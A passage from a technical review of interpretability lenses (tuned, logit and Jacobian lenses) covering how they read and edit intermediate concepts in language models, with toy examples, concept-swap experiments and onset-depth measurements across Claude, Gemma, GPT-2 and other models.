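A tuned lens can pass both tests even if it outputs what later layers will compute from a direction instead of what the direction encodes. For instance, it might map a direction $v$ that encodes "France" straight to "Paris". If later layers compute "Paris" from $v$, erasing $v$ will lower the probability of "Paris" in both the lens's reading and the model's output. The influence of $v$ will be high on both, and the alignment may be close to 1.

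The tests cannot catch this because they compare only outputs, and "France" appears in neither output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this weakness as a trade-off, in which the learned map decodes more accurately but represents less faithfully the point at which the model has finished its computation. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes a related criticism, that the tuned lens's training objective is correlational rather than causal. The 2023 experiments partly answer that criticism by showing that the lens's main directions affect the model, but they do not show that the lens labels those directions correctly.

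Li and Janson's competing lens would not necessarily solve the problem. If the later feed-forward units turn "France" into "Paris", that lens will run them and also output "Paris".

A better test would change what $v$ encodes and check the model's answers to several questions. If $v$ encodes "France", replacing it with the direction for "Japan" should change the model's answers about the capital, currency and language. If $v$ encodes only "Paris", the answer about currency should stay the same. Researchers have made such swaps with the Jacobian lens, on questions whose intermediate steps they knew.

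### Writing "France" into a middle layer

Any such swap needs a vector to write. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* compares two candidates in the small transformer. The first is the layer's average activation over contexts that contain a concept, minus its average over matched contexts that do not. The second is the raw token embedding.

To judge the edits, Oskin put a real mention of the concept in front of the same prompt and recorded the unedited model's output. The table gives the KL divergence between that output and each of the others.

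| Concept | No edit | Vector from the layer's activations | Raw embedding, written late |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.77 | 0.45 | 13–30 |
| ocean | 0.60 | 0.31 | 13–30 |

The vectors from the layer's activations led the model to predict related words such as "Paris", "French" and "Atlantic", while the raw embedding mainly raised the probability of the concept word itself. A divergence of 13 means that the words that would follow a real mention became thousands of times less likely, on a weighted geometric average.

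Oskin concludes that reading a middle layer and editing it need different frames. To read the layer as words, a lens has to map the layer's vectors into the output frame. An edit meant only to make the model say "France" can also use the output frame, because the residual stream carries the addition to the end. But an edit meant to make the model continue as if someone had mentioned France has to use the middle layer's frame, because the next layers respond to directions in that frame.

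The experiment fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it. It used only two target words and one model, and even the better edit removed only 42% of the divergence for "France" and 48% for "ocean". The two writes differed in depth as well as frame, since the raw embedding was written at a late layer, with few layers left to respond to it. Strength also matters, because a weak enough raw-embedding write would leave the divergence close to 0.77, its value with no write. A fairer comparison would write both vectors at the same layer and try a range of strengths for each.

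In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google. They added either a word's unembedding direction or its Jacobian-lens direction to the hidden state at the last token, scaling each to the hidden state's length. On four tasks, the unembedding direction made the chosen word the top prediction at least 90% of the time from layers 6 to 8 onward. The Jacobian-lens direction did so only from layers 22 to 30 onward. Jacobian-lens directions worked better for swapping one entity for another at an earlier token in fact-lookup questions.

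For the same word, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.79 at layer 33. So early in this model, the direction that makes it say a word is almost perpendicular to the one that, on average, leads the later layers to produce the word. This supports Oskin's distinction and shows that a direction can be very effective at changing the output even at layers where the model does not normally store the word along it.

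### Editing with the tuned lens

Neither experiment wrote along a direction taken from a tuned lens, although the lens supplies one. Ignoring normalization, the lens scores a word by multiplying the corrected vector by that word's column $u$ in the unembedding. The change to $h_l$ that raises this score fastest is along

$$A_l^\top u.$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, $A_l^\top u$ for "worst" is (0, 1), which is exactly the direction in which the middle layer encodes that word. In a real model, the direction could also include anything else that helped the lens predict "worst", whether or not the later layers use it.

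No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested edits along these directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the logit lens and the tuned lens as mainly decoding tools, of little use for intervention. Interventions along unembedding directions have worked in Gemma, which suggests that this claim is too strong for the logit lens, at least when the aim is to make the model say a particular word.

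Results with probes suggest a change that might make a tuned lens more useful for editing. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes restricting probes to the directions that most affect later layers. The restricted probes were substantially better for steering the model, and their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unrestricted probes had evidently been using some directions that helped predict the concept but had little effect on the model. A similar restriction on the tuned lens would make it harder for the lens to rely on information the model doesn't use, though the lens could still print "Paris" for "France".

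A failed edit would not prove that a reading was wrong. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), some Jacobian-lens directions could be used to read a concept in models built on Qwen, but adding them did not change the output at any strength.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to choose which feed-forward units to switch off, but they did not edit the model along the lens's directions. They decoded each unit's output vector, ranked the units by how toxic the decoded words were, and switched off the most toxic ones. In OPT 125M, switching off 20 units reduced the share of toxic outputs from 0.50 to 0.43 when the units were selected with the logit lens, and to 0.39 with the tuned lens. Perplexity barely changed. However, the method did not reduce the share by more than 2% in any of the four other models they tried.

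Part of the reason may be that the words a lens decodes from a vector are unreliable names for it. In a small Pythia model, Belrose and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the decoded words were to one another. For the vectors that feed-forward units write, the tuned lens scored 0.163 and the logit lens 0.080. After they shuffled the weights, the scores were still 0.153 and 0.069. Most of the apparent gain in coherence therefore came from the tuned lens itself, which decodes even scrambled vectors into related words.

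In the small transformer, a readable name also didn't mean that a unit could be edited without side effects. Oskin edited individual units to promote a chosen token and measured how much the output changed at positions where the unit was inactive. Units whose writes were readable through the logit lens tended to cause more of these unwanted changes (rank correlation 0.48), while units that were nearly always fully on or fully off tended to cause fewer (−0.56). A unit's pattern of activity therefore predicted the side effects of an edit better than its readability did.

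## Tests on prompts with known intermediate steps

Neither of the 2023 causal tests checks what a direction encodes, so a lens that printed "Paris" for a direction encoding "France" could pass both. Prompts with a known intermediate step make that check possible. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model presumably has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens that shows "spider" in the middle layers has detected this step. If it shows "8" there instead, it may be reporting the eventual output while the model still holds only the intermediate concept.

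An early "8" doesn't prove that the lens missed a step, because the model might have memorized the whole sentence and never worked out "spider". Researchers therefore also need evidence that the model uses the step, which they usually get by changing the step and checking whether the answer changes to match.

### How skipping ahead arises

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, there is no normalization, and the unembedding reads "worst", "best" and "opposite" from the first, second and third axes. At a middle layer, the vector at the final position is (0, 0, 2), so it encodes only "opposite". A later attention head brings in the answer from another position. In nine out of ten training texts that produce this vector, the head adds (4, 0, 0) and the model predicts "worst". In the tenth, it adds (0, 4, 0) and the model predicts "best".

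The middle-layer vector is the same in all ten texts, so a lens gives the same reading for all of them. Its KL loss is lowest when that reading equals the average of the ten final outputs.

| | worst | best | opposite | Average KL divergence from final output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output, nine texts in ten | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | |
| Final output, tenth text | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | |
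| Direct projection | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 2.26 |
| Best translator | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The translator produces its reading by mapping most of the vector's component along the third axis onto the first. The vector has no component along "worst", and the model has not yet brought the word to this position. The lens outputs "worst" because vectors like this one usually precede that word, and it would do so even for the text in which the model goes on to output "best". Any score based on the final output would still rank the translator far above the direct projection, even though the direct projection names the concept correctly.

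The causal tests could catch this version of the problem, because erasing the third axis would change the lens's reading a lot but barely change the model's answer, which comes from elsewhere. The tests would miss the problem if a later feed-forward unit instead turned "opposite" into "worst", as in the "France" example.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic take the lens's matrix from the model's derivatives instead of training it to match the output. For each layer, they average the Jacobian, the matrix of first-order effects that the layer's vectors have on the final-layer vectors:

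$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right].$$

The average covers every position $t$, every position $t'$ at or after it, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. The lens is then

$$\text{JacobianLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(J_l h_l).$$

The logit lens is the special case $J_l = I$. The tuned lens has the same form, with a trained matrix $A_l$ in place of $J_l$ and an added vector $b_l$. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens can show a word that the model is unlikely to output next but might output later.

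In the toy example, suppose that what the attention head adds doesn't depend on the vector at the final position. Then the derivative of the final vector with respect to the middle-layer vector is the identity, so the Jacobian lens reads "opposite" at 0.79, as the direct projection does.

The Jacobian lens gives a different result if a feed-forward unit makes the conversion by reading the third axis and writing twice that amount along the first. The final vector is still (4, 0, 2), but the derivative now includes the conversion. A Jacobian computed from this prompt alone sends (0, 0, 2) to (4, 0, 2), and the lens gives "worst" a probability of 0.87. Averaging over prompts reduces this effect. If the unit makes the conversion in only one prompt out of ten, the averaged matrix gives (0.4, 0, 2), and "opposite" is again the top word, at 0.75. Gurnee and colleagues average because they want to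 separate a model's general tendency to say a concept from what it does with the concept in one context. But if the model makes a conversion in nearly every context, the averaged matrix will still include it, and the Jacobian lens will also skip the intermediate step.

The two kinds of lens are also closer mathematically than they look. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a theoretical study of the Jacobian lens, relates it to the best linear readout through a version of Stein's lemma. The lemma concerns a vector $x$ that follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

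$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)].$$

The left side is the average derivative of $g$, and the right side contains the slopes of the best linear prediction of $g$ from $x$. If hidden states were Gaussian and the output depended on nothing else, averaging derivatives would give the same matrix as a least-squares fit to the output, so the Jacobian lens would be just as prone to skipping ahead as that fit. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, and the output also depends on other positions, as it does in the first version of the toy example. We need experiments to measure how much these departures help.

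### Individual prompts on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues first compared the three lenses on six prompts chosen to illustrate how the logit lens and the tuned lens fail. The table covers five of them and gives depth as a percentage of the network.

| Prompt | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question whose answer is "red", by way of "Mars" | "color", "Mars", "red" | Fragments below 58%, then "Mars", "red" | "red" from 38% onward |
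| Antonym of the Chinese word for "small" | "opposite", "big" or "large", the Chinese answer | Much the same | The Chinese answer |
| Working out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence | "arithmetic", "math", "nine", "seven" | "nine", "seven" | "nine" only at lower ranks |
| Amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein | A coherent series of concepts | Mostly noise | The next letter of the sequence |
| Face drawn in keyboard characters | A coherent series of concepts | Mostly noise | Whitespace |

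The arithmetic prompt distinguishes hidden steps from upcoming words especially clearly. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the vector at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". From earlier to later layers, the Jacobian lens's top words went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers they switched to "edly", the next token. The model's output contained neither number, so a lens that reproduced the output perfectly would have shown only "edly".

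Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens "too good at its job" because they think it picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be and then shows the most likely token of that kind. If so, an early "red" may be only a guess at a common colour. A similar question about Neptune would help to test this. If the tuned lens showed "blue" at the same depth, the vector would have to contain some information about the planet. If it showed "red" again, the reading for Mars would be weak evidence that the answer was even recoverable.

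On an antonym prompt, a tuned lens showed "opposite" at layer 5 of Oskin's small transformer. On Claude, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens showed "opposite", while the tuned lens mainly showed the answer. A tuned lens can therefore show an intermediate concept in one model and hide a similar one in another. Oskin trained the lens differently, using ridge regression, and also applied it to the writes of separate components.

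### Scores over six sets of prompts

For a larger comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, covering multi-hop facts, associations, multilingual questions, orders of operations, poetry and typos. Each prompt required a known single-token concept that was neither in the input nor the same as the predicted output. They took lens readings at one chosen position in each prompt. A lens recovers the concept at $k$ if the concept is among its top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the recovery rates for a range of $k$ into one score, which is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first.

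The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop facts and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored below both and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry.

Those two near-zero scores are partly a result of where the researchers took the readings. They read the association prompts at a full stop and the poetry prompts at a line break, where the next token carries little information about the content. A lens trained to show the next token can't be expected to show anything else there. The multi-hop prompts are a fairer test because an ordinary user would expect the tuned lens to be informative just before an answer.

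The order reverses when the researchers score the same lenses on the model's output.

| Measure | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the intermediate concept | Best | Second | Worst |
| Effect on the output of erasing the concept's direction (multi-hop) | About double the others | Lower | Lower |
| Matching the model's next-token distribution | Worst at most depths | Second at most depths | Best at every depth |

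The last row is the task the tuned lens was built for. The 2023 paper's title refers to eliciting "latent predictions", and the tuned lens is still the best of the three for finding how early a linear map can recover a model's answer. But an early answer is not a sign that the model has finished the steps before it. Gurnee and colleagues go further and say that the tuned lens is less useful than either alternative for inspecting internal computation. Their scores support this for prompts with hidden steps, although they developed the competing lens and designed the test.

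They also found that the tuned lens's advantage in early layers came from its learned vector $b_l$, which is the same for every input. In roughly the first third of the network, the trained matrix was close to the identity, and removing $b_l$ made the readings almost the same as the logit lens's. This constant may also be why early tuned-lens readings in other models favour very common words. Anyone who finds a suggestive word in an early reading can test it by removing $b_l$. If the word disappears, and also turns up on unrelated prompts when $b_l$ is present, it probably has nothing to do with the prompt.

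### Swapping one concept for another

To check that the model uses the steps the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the model. Each word has a direction at layer $l$, which is its row of $W_U J_l$ in their notation. Let the matrix $V$ have two columns, the directions for "spider" and "ant". The swap measures how much of each the vector contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

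$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the directions usually overlap. Suppose "spider" is (1, 0, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the vector is (2, 0, 5). The dot product with "ant" is 1.2, but only because "ant" partly points towards "spider". The pseudoinverse gives the correct coefficients, 2 for "spider" and 0 for "ant", and swapping them produces (1.2, 1.6, 5).

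Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the answer changed to the one the replacement implied in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On all three models, swaps along Jacobian-lens directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. This appears to be the only recent study to have edited a model along the tuned lens's own directions.

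The direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers themselves and comparing the depths at which the two swaps worked. If both swaps changed the answer directly, they should have taken effect at about the same depth, but the swap of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network.

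Arithmetic gives an even clearer demonstration. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate values are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 greatly raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A direction that merely pushed the model towards one answer could not produce different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the later layers were evidently calculating with 63.

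In Opus 4.5, the Jacobian lens ranked 21 first at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. To check this timing without the lens, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts with different intermediate values and added the differences between these averages to the model one layer at a time. Changing 21 affected the answer at around 71%, changing 42 at around 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. On this prompt, the Jacobian lens showed each value at about the depth where the model used it.

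Gurnee and colleagues also applied the same France-to-China swap to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. All three answers changed to the ones for China, as they should if the direction encodes the country and not only its capital. Results were less consistent across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, which the Jacobian lens showed only weakly. So, at least for countries, many of the directions carry a concept that several computations can use.

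The lens directions might still be only one of several ways to change these answers. To test this, the researchers built a separate direction for each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it. They split each direction into a part that a small number of Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part contained only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the concept's Jacobian-lens components at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, which suggests that most of its effect passed through those components in later layers.

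### The replication on GPT-2

An independent replication on the smallest GPT-2 seems at first to contradict all this. The Jacobian lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers compared, on 60 prompts that had played no part in fitting it. The logit lens's median rank for the correct token stayed between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's was in the thousands at early layers. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens lost at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other, with a median rank of 221 against the logit lens's 220. (A rank of 1 is better than a rank of 100.)

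But the correct token in this test was the model's own top prediction for the next token, so the test measured how well each lens recovered the output. The Jacobian lens was worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network on Claude too, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a good reason not to use the Jacobian lens to trace GPT-2's predictions, but it gives no evidence about hidden steps, because none of the prompts had a known one.

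The replication also tested predictions of the tokens one to five positions further on, which a lens averaged over later positions might be expected to predict well. At layer 9, the Jacobian lens did 8 to 9 nats worse at every distance, giving those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower on a geometric average. The first fit used only 30 text sequences, but using 150 changed little. On Claude, 10 prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two at recovering intermediate concepts.

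An output-based score can easily mislead. In one attempt to fix the Jacobian lens, keeping only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries made the lens win at 7 of the 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens over all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. The next token is often a common one, so a lens that always favours common tokens can rank the next token highly without using any information from the prompt.

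### Tests on Gemma

Outsiders can repeat the readings and swaps on Google's Gemma models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, tries a version of the spider prompt on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4b-pt. With the logit lens, early readings are ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. This is a single prompt, but the two lenses differ in the same way as in the Claude comparisons.

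Zahedi and colleagues ran a larger test on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Their prompts had the form "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the intermediate step is "Texas" and the answer is "Austin". They used the 25 American and 30 world questions that the model answered correctly.

| | American cities | World cities |
|---|---|---|
| First layer with the state or country in the top five at the city token, Jacobian lens (median) | 7 | 15 |
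| The same, logit lens | 22 | 24 |
| Success of a swap at the city token, Jacobian-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same, logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Best success of a swap at the last token, Jacobian-lens directions | 8% | 22% |

A wrong state never entered either lens's top five at the city token, so the early readings of "Texas" don't just reflect a general tendency to show American states. The swap at the city token worked about as well as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about a different city. Both results support the claim that the Jacobian lens can find a step the model uses.

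The last row shows that the order of readings can mislead. At the last token, the Jacobian lens showed the state before the capital in 92% of the American questions, with median layers of 23 and 27, as would be expected if the model worked out "Austin" from "Texas" there. But swapping "Texas" for "California" at that position almost never produced "Sacramento", and in the Dallas example the model answered "California" instead. The model had used "Texas" at the city token, and the copy at the last token played little part in finding the capital. The order of "nine" and "seven" in the 3² − 2 example is therefore suggestive, but it does not by itself show that the model calculated "seven" from "nine" at that position.

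For world cities, the capital appeared at the last token no later than the country in 77% of cases. Zahedi and colleagues say that a memorized link from city to capital would produce this pattern. But swapping the country at the city token changed the answer in 98% of pairs. The model evidently used the country on most of these questions, so a step's absence at one position is weak evidence that the model skipped it.

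None of the Gemma tests included a tuned lens. Barez and colleagues and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* both repeat the finding that the tuned lens skips ahead, but they rely on Anthropic's experiments. A collection of invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes an independent replication of some of the paper's results on an open-weight model, though its summary doesn't mention the tuned lens. The toy example gives a good reason to expect skipping in other models, but how often it happens in them is still unknown. Anthropic has released its code and test prompts, so repeating the comparison on an open model should be fairly easy.

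### What the Jacobian lens misses

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to have limited but useful applications in practice, such as generating hypotheses about odd behaviour. One limit is that the lens has directions only for single vocabulary tokens. It showed "black" when Claude was processing a scenario involving blackmail, and "phot" on a prompt whose hidden step was photosynthesis. A reader who didn't know what to look for could easily misread either fragment.

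Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, and averaged the model's hidden states at the end of those passages. They adjusted the averages for the way hidden states normally vary. The lens found "photosynthesis" and "blackmail" as whole words, but it also sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers. Like the tuned lens, it learns which states tend to precede a word, so this is further evidence that skipping ahead comes from fitting a lens to the output, not from the tuned lens's particular training procedure.

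Averaging over contexts also introduces errors. On antonym questions in Gemma, Zahedi and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens ranked a word only about 200th at the word's own position at layer 4, while it ranked a country first or second from layer 1 on. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. They explain that the average keeps only a word's consistent effects, and a word such as "flat" has different effects in different contexts. Swaps along these directions succeeded for only one antonym pair out of 100, but copying in the whole vector worked for 80%, so the model did represent the word even though the lens's direction for it was wrong.

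A lens built from effects on words can also miss information that the model uses but is not about to output as words. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue passages with fixed-width lines. It broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. When they asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared at many positions. They then replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties. In their main example, the model's stated count changed from 46 to 65, but the same replacement did not move the line break.

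## The depth at which answers appear across many prompts

A relevant word in the lens reading of a single prompt may be a coincidence, so several research groups have measured how deep in the network answers appear across hundreds or thousands of prompts. Their results range from the first layer to the last few. Some of this variation comes from differences in models and tasks, but much of it comes from which lens the researchers use and what they count as an appearance.

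### What counts as an onset

The onset layer is the first layer at which a chosen token meets a stated criterion under a given lens. In an invented example, we can follow the token "Paris", which a model eventually outputs for some prompt, through 12 layers.

| Layer (invented data) | Rank of "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,100 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 350 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 38 | 0.004 |
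| 4 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.64 |

"Paris" first enters the top ten at layer 4, first reaches rank one at layer 6, and stays at rank one from layer 9 on. Depending on which criterion they use, a researcher could correctly report that the answer appears a third, half or three quarters of the way through the network. If the criterion is a probability of at least 0.5, the answer appears at layer 11.

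Criteria based on a first appearance tend to give early onsets, because a token whose rank fluctuates has to meet the criterion at only one layer. The "from here on" criterion tends to give late onsets instead. If "Paris" slipped to second place at layer 11, its onset would move from layer 9 to layer 12.

Averaging ranks over prompts can distort the results further. If the answer ranks first on 99 prompts and 5,000th on one, its mean rank is about 51, and a plot of mean ranks would suggest that the model had made little progress toward the answer.

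The depth also depends on whether the chosen token is the model's output or the correct answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models classification prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels, and used the logit lens to track the correct answer. In the 28-layer GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correctly and incorrectly labeled examples until about layer 13 or 14. After that, accuracy fell with the incorrect labels, and stopping at layer 16 gave higher accuracy than running the whole model on all but one dataset. In such a case, the correct answer has a first onset but no lasting one. Switching off five attention heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap on average, so the late reversal comes from the model's computation rather than the lens. Belrose and colleagues found the same rise and fall with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

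### How a more flexible lens moves the onset

A tuned lens is trained at each layer to match the model's final output, so it tends to rank that output higher than the logit lens does. The answer therefore appears at an earlier layer, even though the model's vectors are the same. In the "best of times" trace, it appeared six layers earlier.

A powerful enough lens could make every answer appear at layer 1. For example, a lens could take the vectors at every position and run a copy of the model's remaining layers on them. It would return the model's exact final output on any prompt, because the early vectors determine everything that follows. The onset would then be useless as a measure of when the model computes anything. A tuned lens is far weaker, since it reads one position through an affine map, but it can still do some of the later layers' computation.

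Lombardo and colleagues measured the difference on Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They trained tuned lenses on 226 million tokens, divided each network into three phases, and counted how often each lens ranked the model's final output token first.

| Phase | Average share of depth | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | from about 20% to 35% of positions | about 1% |
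| Middle | 59% | rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Last | 21% | above 56% | 30–50% |

The reported tuned-lens score at layer 1 is about 20% in one place and 28–33% in another. Some of these early hits probably need very little context. For example, "States" is a good guess after "United", even without any earlier words.

The logit lens gives a rough upper limit on the layer where the model computes an answer, because the model has probably computed the answer once it lies in the directions that $W_U$ reads. The tuned lens gives a rough lower limit, provided that an answer is linearly readable as soon as the model has computed it. For many tokens in these eight models, the two limits differ by most of the network's depth.

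The three phases come from the geometry of the tuned lens itself. For each layer, Lombardo and colleagues took the $k$ directions in which the lens makes its largest corrections, and compared the resulting subspace with the next layer's:

$$\text{similarity}_l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r.$$

The $\theta_r$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces, found by pairing their directions, starting with the closest pair. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have angles of 0° and 90°, so their similarity is 0.5. Across the layers, the similarity rises, levels off and then falls, and the two bends in the curve are the phase boundaries.

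They interpret the first phase as introducing several candidate tokens, the middle phase as raising one above the others, and the last phase as writing that token where the unembedding can read it. The curves are convincingly hump-shaped, but the number of phases is partly built into the method, which looks for one bend in each half of the network and so will divide any such curve into three. The tuned lens's hit rate also rises smoothly across both phase boundaries.

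The evidence that the model represents several candidates at once is also fairly weak. At layer 1, the model's final token is in the lens's top five about twice as often as it is first. A lens with uncertain predictions would produce that pattern whether the model represented five candidates or none. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that interventions would be a stronger test.

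### Whether early layers guess

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes language models as "early statistical guessers" whose later layers refine the guess. Gupta and colleagues ran existing tuned lenses on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early top tokens differed from the final prediction. When the early token was rare, it differed nearly every time.

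These numbers show that early vectors contain little of the information that determines the next word. It is less clear that the model is guessing. Suppose that a lens cannot tell ten positions apart. At three of them, the model's final output gives "the" a probability of 0.9, and at the other seven it gives 0.9 to a different noun each time. The best translator returns the average of the ten outputs, in which "the" has about 0.27 and each noun about 0.09. So "the" is the top word in all ten early readings, but the final output has a different top word at seven of the ten positions. This pattern is much like the one in Pythia, even though the model made no early guess of "the".

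Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for bias in the lens. They found that its average probability for each token in early layers matches the final layer's average. The lens in the ten-position example would also pass this check, since "the" averages 0.27 in both cases. They also retrained a lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. This makes it less likely that the lens favours "the" merely because it was common in training. But it doesn't show whether the guess comes from the model or from the lens, which would also predict common tokens when given an uninformative vector.

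Under the logit lens, by contrast, most top tokens at the same early layers are outside the thousand most frequent. The paper attributes this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers, and notes that most of the vocabulary is rare, so meaningless readings will mostly be rare words. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that the common words appear only with the trained lens. Showing that the model makes these guesses would require changing a supposed guess and finding that later layers respond.

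#### Easy words and hard words

The same study found that determiners such as "the" first reach rank one at about layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reach rank one closer to layer 20. The paper concludes that easier words need less computation.

If the lens returns "the" by default, though, it will be right from the first layer wherever the model eventually outputs "the". Gupta and colleagues got the same order with a stricter criterion, the last time a token crosses each rank threshold. That doesn't remove the problem, because a default word that turns out to be correct can rank first at every layer. It would be more informative to find the layer at which readings for positions where the model will output "the" begin to differ from readings elsewhere.

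Names are safer to count because the lens is unlikely to return them by default. On factual questions that the models answered correctly, one-token answers first reached rank one at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. The first token of a longer answer reached rank one at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first, second and third tokens appeared at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively.

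The decline within an answer is easy to explain, because once the model has produced "New York", it can guess "City" without recalling where the Statue of Liberty is. The gap between short and long answers is harder to interpret, because they answer different questions and the longer names may be less familiar. The gap also disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact.

#### Choosing among fixed options

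Gupta and colleagues then gave the models tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, such as the letters A to D or "positive" and "negative". In the tuned-lens readings, the valid options usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and their order kept changing after that.

To test this without a lens, they copied a vector from one layer on a sentiment question into the same layer on a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with a letter when they copied the vector at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. At the later layers, the vector evidently carried the set of possible answers, and the remaining layers did not replace that set.

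In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the lens's top tokens were exactly the valid options. In Llama3-8B, the top tokens met this criterion only after the switch. The lens often ranked "neutral" alongside "positive", or a lowercase letter alongside three capital ones, and the criterion did not count "neutral" or the lowercase letter as valid. The criterion seems to have caused the disagreement, since an almost complete set of options was at the top much earlier.

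### Family stories under the logit lens

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close each vector is to one that the unembedding could already turn into the answer, not what the vector would become after more processing.

The prompts are short stories about families. One states that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". Each story chains together two to ten such relations. There are 100 stories of each length and 14 possible answers. The models come from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and have up to 14 billion parameters.

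In every model, the logit lens gives the 14 family words a very high combined probability from around two thirds of the way through the network. Phi-4 reaches this point earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest. This criterion is loose, because the combined probability may be high before the model has determined which relative is the answer.

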